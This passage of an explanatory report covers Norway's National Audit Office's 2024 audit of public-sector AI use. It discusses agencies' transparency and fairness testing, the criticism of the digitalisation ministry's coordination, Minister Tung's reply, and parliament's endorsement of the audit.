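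There were weaknesses even in the stronger areas. The agencies had assessed the risks of their cloud platforms and data handling, but not of the algorithms. They had not set quality targets for deciding when a model was good enough to use. Some documentation was out of date or did not explain why the developers had chosen one model over another. At St. Olavs, staff had used the same samples to adapt the microscope and to validate it. This makes the validation less convincing, because a system may do better on samples it has been adjusted to than on new ones. The Pension Fund thought that common templates, in addition to the Digitalisation Agency's general guidance, would help smaller agencies in particular.

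Transparency varied more. The Labour Inspection Authority started with a simple model. When it moved to a more complicated one in 2023, it prepared to calculate SHAP values, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a particular result. The tax administration calculated them too. St. Olavs hospital did not know what type of algorithm its microscope used and could not explain the results. It had listed transparency as a wish when buying the microscope but had not followed this up.

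The audit office wrote in its main document that all four agencies informed outsiders that they used AI, but in its full report that only two had published information about using AI in their casework. The tax administration argued that the law did not require it to explain the model to taxpayers, and that doing so could conflict with the purpose of the inspections.

### The argument about equal treatment

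Equal treatment was the other weak area. None of the three agencies that built their own systems had documented tests of whether the input data or the results represented different groups. The tax administration had tested whether its model worked equally well for different kinds of deductions, but not for different groups of people. St. Olavs had compared organs and types of cancer, and thought comparing groups of patients was irrelevant when the system analysed single cells. The hospital did not know what data the supplier had trained the system on.

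All four agencies nevertheless thought they ensured equal treatment well. They argued that everyone went through the same system and calculations, and that a person who could discover mistakes was always involved. They also thought any bias would have small consequences because the system never made the decision alone.

The auditors answered that discrimination can also occur when AI only supports a human decision. Their framework mainly uses group fairness, which compares how often a system makes mistakes for different groups. These error rates can differ even when the system uses the same formula for everyone. In an invented example, a model checks 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose tax deductions are all correct, and wrongly selects 150 of the women (15 per cent) and 50 of the men (5 per cent). If caseworkers inspect all 200, they will find that the deductions are correct and nobody will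 pay the wrong tax, but three times as many women as men will have gone through a needless inspection. A caseworker who sees one case at a time may never notice this difference.

Human involvement gives better protection at the Pension Fund, where a caseworker calculates every pension anyway. Bias could still matter there, because if the model were less accurate for men, who are a minority of the fund's members, it might miss more of the caseworkers' mistakes in men's pensions.

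The Pension Fund had tried to prevent bias by leaving out name, age, gender and marital status. The auditors did not consider this sufficient, because other information can reveal the same characteristics. Vocational education, for instance, is related to gender, so a model that uses it can partly reconstruct gender.

The Labour Inspection Authority argued that its selection would not be skewed even if its model was, because it used the model only within selected groups of similar businesses. This protects against unfair differences between the groups. But the model could still rank some businesses within a group too high, and since it was trained on the results of earlier inspections, it could repeat any bias in those results. Discrimination law does not protect businesses in the same way as people, but the authority must still have objective reasons for treating one business differently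 from another.

Testing for fairness can be difficult because an agency has to choose which kind of fairness to measure, and it often cannot satisfy every definition at once. It also needs to know which groups people belong to, and collecting this information can conflict with privacy. The auditors thought agencies had to deal with too many such questions on their own. These difficulties are a better explanation for the missing tests on ethnicity than for the missing comparisons of women and men.

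Riksrevisjonen agreed with the agencies that the consequences were small for the four systems as they were then used. But it was concerned that the same habits could continue in later systems with more influence over people's lives.

Other researchers found a similar lack of attention to discrimination. *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector in Norway* (2024) drew on 19 interviews and a survey of 200 organisations to study public AI projects, particularly those using personal data. Few of the projects using personal data had reached regular operation, and the risk of discrimination was not a significant concern. Most projects gave more attention to ethics, fairness and transparency. A project team can care about a principle without documenting or testing it, so this finding does not necessarily conflict with the audit's weak results on transparency.

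## The criticism of the ministry and the minister's reply

Agencies in different sectors had faced the same questions about privacy law, data and fairness. A coordinating ministry exists largely to handle such shared problems, so the auditors examined what the ministry had done about them. They interviewed its officials in September 2023, before the change of ministry, and again in spring 2024.

The ministry's main defence was the sector principle, which makes each ministry responsible for AI in its own area. It told Riksrevisjonen that it had no authority over the other ministries and mostly had to rely on "pedagogical" means such as guidelines and circulars. Others were also responsible for some of the practical tools, such as IT infrastructure for research, which came under the Ministry of Education and Research. The ministry added that AI was fairly new and would take time to adopt. The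 auditors replied that the tax administration had started using its first model in 2014.

The ministry's lack of authority limits what it can do, but several of the auditors' findings concern steps it could have taken without anyone's permission, such as evaluating its own strategy or giving its directorate more to do.

### The 51 measures of the 2020 strategy

Norway adopted its AI strategy in January 2020, after Finland (2017), Sweden (2018) and Denmark (2019), according to an OECD overview that the auditors cited. The ministry tracked the strategy's 51 measures and in November 2023 counted 21 as completed and 12 as started. The other 18 were ongoing tasks or had moved into other strategies and processes. The ministry and its directorate Digdir were responsible for more than half of the measures.

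The ministry said that it had carried out or begun most of the strategy, but nobody had evaluated the results. Digdir said an evaluation would be difficult because the strategy had no action plan. In most of the measures the government promised to "present" or "establish" something, but in others it promised only to consider it. A measure could be marked as completed because the government had published a white paper, which is little evidence that agencies found it easier to use AI afterwards.

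The ministry also told the auditors that the strategy had not provided for a *satsing* on AI, and that AI was not a goal in itself. *Satsing* can mean either a priority or an investment, and the National Audit Office of Norway translated it here as "financial commitment". But in its own budget proposals, the ministry had told the Storting that the strategy set the direction for Norway's *satsing* on AI. The two statements are compatible if the ministry meant only that the strategy came with no new money, though a member of parliament reading the budget could reasonably have expected more.

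### No overview of AI use

The ministry had not mapped how the public sector used AI. It referred the auditors to a list of projects that Digdir kept with NORA, a research consortium of Norwegian universities, colleges and institutes. NORA had compiled the list from available information and direct contact with those involved, so it was incomplete, and there were no plans to update it systematically. The ministry had not commissioned the list, and neither the ministry nor Digdir had acted on it.

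The ministry also had no systematic knowledge of where AI could be most useful, and no overview of which sectors had a legal basis for using personal data. It considered the question of where AI could be most useful a matter for each sector. This is reasonable for decisions about individual systems, since the tax administration, for example, knows better than any ministry which deductions are worth checking. It is a weaker argument against counting systems across the state, which no single sector can do. In practice, the audit office's letters to the agencies became the broadest survey of the subject.

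The ministry's department for employer policy has since commissioned a study from Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau, *Kunnskapsgrunnlag om generativ KI i statlige virksomheter*. It covers whether and how state employers use generative AI, how they organise this use and what effects it may have. The study and the employer survey provide some of the missing information, but only about generative AI, not about the systems that agencies had built to select cases or calculate pensions.

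### The working group and the Digitalisation Agency

In 2018 the ministry set up a working group on AI that includes all the ministries. The group discussed the coming digital strategy and the EU's AI Act, and its members shared news from their sectors. Members also used the group as a network of contacts between meetings. The ministry was pleased with the group and gave it a new mandate in spring 2024.

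However, the ministry said that the group did not usually discuss the problems agencies had when developing or using AI. The auditors therefore found it hard to see that the ministry had used the group for anything but exchanging information. The ministry had also named the group as a place where others could learn how one sector had solved a legal problem with AI and data, which would be difficult if the agencies' problems rarely came up.

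Digdir is supposed to be the government's main tool for coordinated digitalisation. At the time of the audit it had about two full-time positions for AI, or roughly one for every 100 agencies the auditors had written to. A ministry steers a directorate mainly through an annual allocation letter, which sets the directorate's budget and priorities. The letters to Digdir from 2019 to 2023 mentioned AI once, in a March 2022 supplement that assigned it to write guidance on responsible use. This was Digdir's only task under the strategy.

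Digdir published the guide in 2023 and described it as still under development. It is fairly general and links to more detailed material from bodies such as the Data Protection Authority. The auditors found little in it about how to follow the ethical principles in practice. For example, there was no agreed method for detecting whether an algorithm works worse for some groups than others.

Digdir had no figures on how many people used the guide, though many asked about generative AI. It had also opened an online forum for discussing AI in the public sector, but four of the six threads contained only the opening post. Digdir saw a great need for more guidance, but said it would have to provide this within its existing resources.

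Some coordination came from the agencies. Employees at Nav, the tax administration and elsewhere had started a professional forum for AI in central government, which Digdir later took over. The ministry listed this forum under the strategy's measure on sharing best practice. It noted that Digdir would need an assignment to do such work more systematically, but never gave it one. The ministry told the auditors that it thought steering Digdir through individual assignments was inefficient and that it was considering doing so less. That may be sensible if a directorate has enough staff and a clear enough general mandate to set its own priorities. By then, Digdir had made responsible use of AI one of its four main goals.

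### The missing review of legislation

In the 2020 strategy, the government promised to review legislation that stood in the way of appropriate and desired uses of AI in the public and private sectors. The ministry had made itself responsible for the review. In 2023 it still listed the review as "started" and planned to find out which sectors had the greatest difficulties, then work with the ministries concerned. The auditors concluded that no such review had taken place.

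The ministry replied that the strategy did not call for a broad review, and that the sector ministries and agencies had to assess their own needs. It also argued that privacy law requires a precise legal basis for using personal data, and that a general provision for the whole state could hardly be precise enough. The rules would therefore have to go into the separate acts for each sector.

This is a good argument against one general provision, but it does not show that a review was unnecessary. The ministry could have compared the sectors' laws, found out which agencies had a clear basis for developing AI, and still left each ministry to write its own amendment. The auditors thought a review across sectors would have shown more clearly where agencies needed common guidance. The ministry's narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the measure, which covered the public and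 private sectors.

The ministry suspected that some agencies used the complexity of privacy law as an excuse not to do the necessary assessments. This may be true of some, but the Pension Fund spent two years on one assessment, and Nav took its question to the Data Protection Authority and still did not get the clarity it needed.

In summer 2023 the government appointed a fast-working group, led by the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, to plan how Norway would adopt the AI Act and consider whether the country needed further rules. In November the group reported that it had found no need for additional regulation as a result of the Act. It considered guidance on existing law at least as necessary as new national rules, and warned that doubt about the law could slow projects and research. In May 2024 the equality ombud published a study that differed on one point, concluding that the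 Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act needed a review so that it would better capture discrimination by algorithms.

In late 2023 six members of parliament, including Anne Kristine Linnestad, put forward 20 proposals on AI, and Stortinget's committee on local government asked Tung to assess them. The first proposal was close to the missing review. It called for a "digital law wash", a survey of which laws were unclear when applied to technologies such as AI. Tung replied in January 2024, in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Representantforslag om Norges neste steg for kunstig intelligens* (2024), that one such survey could not solve the problem. She cited the fast-working group's advice that each sector should deal with its needs as they arose, including any need for a legal basis for using personal data to develop AI.

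Tung rejected a general review more than seven months before the audit office published its criticism. The government's later bill for the state housing bank follows the same approach.

### Did weak steering hold AI back?

The health sector had the most AI systems and the most explicit instructions. The Ministry of Health and Care Services had written about AI in its hospital plan for 2020–2023. Its letters to the Directorate of Health from 2020 to 2024 included a national project called "Better use of artificial intelligence", and in 2024 it told the regional health authorities to take active steps to develop and use AI. The other ministries the auditors examined mostly left decisions about AI to their agencies, arguing that a ministry should set goals and let agencies choose the technology that best achieves them.

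The comparison does not prove that instructions lead to more AI. The hospitals' registers and research groups would have given them an advantage under any ministry. The auditors counted systems up to spring 2023, so the 2024 instruction cannot explain any of the health sector's systems, although the earlier instructions may have contributed. The tax administration, another heavy user, started working on AI long before the national strategy.

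Practical help may have mattered more than instructions. According to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, a health project could apply to meet lawyers from the Directorate of Health, the medicines agency and the health supervision authority, and get advice on several sets of rules at once. The three authorities would then interpret the rules the same way and learn where the law was unclear. The health ministry could also grant exemptions from the duty of confidentiality to let developers use patient records to build and run tools that support clinical decisions.

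Other parts of the state had little help of this kind, apart from a few places in the regulatory sandbox. More help would plausibly have increased the use of AI. Measuring this effect would require comparing sectors that have similar data and expertise but are steered differently, and there are too few ministries to do this well. The audit therefore provides much better evidence that the ministry left common problems unsolved than that this caused the low uptake.

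### The verdict and the recommendations

The National Audit Office of Norway graded the ministry's work "unsatisfactory". In its view, the ministry ensured that information was shared at a general level but had done little to solve the larger problems. In spring 2024 the ministry had said that it now saw skills and guidance as needs common to all sectors, but was unsure how involved it should be in each sector. The auditors pointed out that these issues had been central for years.

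The auditors accepted that each sector must decide whether and how much to use AI. They disagreed with the ministry about everything the sectors have in common, such as infrastructure, data sharing and the interpretation of privacy law. They did not think Norway could get a world-class AI infrastructure if each sector handled these on its own, or if the ministry merely continued its existing activities.

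The audit office recommended that the ministry take a stronger coordinating role and push more actively for responsible use, by:

- developing its policy instruments so that agencies have adequate infrastructure, common digital solutions, good data and the right mix of skills;
- helping to clarify the rules and ensure that agencies interpret them in the same way;
- ensuring a common understanding of the ethical principles, with guidance on how to follow them in practice.

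### Tung's letter of 7 August 2024

Tung replied that she was glad the auditors had examined the subject, and said she agreed that the public sector must become better at using AI. She neither disputed nor expressly accepted the criticism of the coordination. She noted that the audit covered 2018 to 2023, and that the government had created the new ministry in 2024 because it had itself identified many of the same weaknesses.

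Tung also took a different view of the sector principle from the one her officials had relied on in interviews. She wrote that it could obstruct digitalisation, because the difficulties are often the same in every sector. This was close to the auditors' own argument. Her letter, which Riksrevisjonen attached to its report, contained these main plans:

| Area | What Tung planned in August 2024 | Deadline or amount |
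|---|---|---|
| Digital strategy | A new national strategy, including how Norway should develop, use and regulate AI | Autumn 2024 |
| Computing power and language models | A national AI infrastructure, with models suited to Norwegian and Sámi languages and Norwegian society | None given |
| AI Act | Bringing the Act into Norwegian law and deciding which bodies would enforce it | Enforcement structure in place by 2026 |
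| Guidance | Building on the regulatory sandbox, improving Digdir's guidance and coordinating advice better | None given |
| Research | More research on AI and digital technology, including four to six AI centres | NOK 1 billion over five years, centres in 2025 |
| Data sharing | Quick follow-up of a proposed act to make public data easier to find and reuse | None given |

Tung had already described the research money and the preparations for the AI Act in her January letter, before the auditors sent the ministries their draft. Her plans for guidance respond more directly to the audit, but they are among the vaguest. She promised to "look more closely" at how to coordinate guidance, and set no date or budget. On skills, she said that educating more technologists was only part of the solution, and that she would use the new strategy to consider how to raise digital competence in the public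 sector.

Some of the plans also match the problems the auditors found better than others. Computing power and language models would mainly help those who develop or adapt large models. An agency that is unsure whether it may train a small model on its own case files needs legal clarification first. Tung wrote that the AI Act would make things more predictable for Norwegian organisations, but the auditors had already warned that adapting to the Act would not by itself remove the uncertainty about existing law. The data-sharing act came closer to addressing a problem agencies had reported, although making data easier to find does not settle whether an agency may use personal data to develop AI.

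Tung did not promise an overview of AI use, an evaluation of the 2020 strategy or the missing review of legislation. The audit office had criticised the lack of all three but had not directly recommended any of them. The review would have been one way to follow the recommendation on clarifying the rules. Without an overview, the ministry will also find it harder to tell whether its new measures work and whether an 80 per cent target has led agencies to use AI for anything important.

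### Parliament's response

The Storting's committee on scrutiny and constitutional affairs delivered its recommendation on 19 November 2024. In Stortinget's *Riksrevisjonens undersøkelse av bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten*, all 11 members, from eight parties, endorsed the audit office's conclusions, its level of criticism and its recommendations. Three of the members were from Tung's Labour Party, including Kari Henriksen, who steered the case through the committee.

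The committee noted Tung's statement that she would follow up the recommendations. It expected her to do so while respecting the sector principle, and added that the government as a whole was responsible for fulfilling the strategy. This gives some support to the ministry's argument that it could not do everything alone, but also makes it harder for the other ministries to treat AI coordination as solely Tung's responsibility.

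The committee noted that the audit used the EU's ethical rules as a standard, although the Storting had not adopted them at the time of the investigation. The Storting endorsed them only when it considered the budget proposal from the 2023–2024 session. The timing matters because the audit office is supposed to measure the government against what the Storting has decided.

The objection has limited force. The government itself adopted the principles in its 2020 strategy, which it then presented to the Storting in its budget proposals. The law also required privacy and equal treatment regardless of any AI strategy. The objection is more relevant to the findings on transparency, where agencies could argue, as the tax administration did, that no law required them to explain their model to the public. The criticism of the ministry's coordination hardly depends on the ethical rules, and the committee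 endorsed that criticism without reservation.

The Socialist Left Party and the Red Party were more worried about the risks. Their members said clearer regulation was essential for AI to develop in a democratic and positive way. They found it troubling that agencies followed the ethical principles to varying degrees and had only partly established frameworks for responsible use. They wanted the government to base any further adoption on those principles.

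The Socialist Left member, Audun Lysbakken, also referred to his party's earlier proposal for an immediate moratorium on new commercial AI tools in the public sector. The proposal would also have required companies to have a licence to collect, use or store public data and personal data. The party argued that AI was being developed largely by and for commercial interests, and that regulation should come first. A moratorium would have worked against Tung's 80 per cent target. Lysbakken did not propose the moratorium again in this case.

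The committee proposed only that the Storting attach the audit report to its minutes, with no instructions to the government and no deadline. If the audit office keeps to its usual three-year interval, it will not re-examine the ministry's coordination of AI before late 2027.
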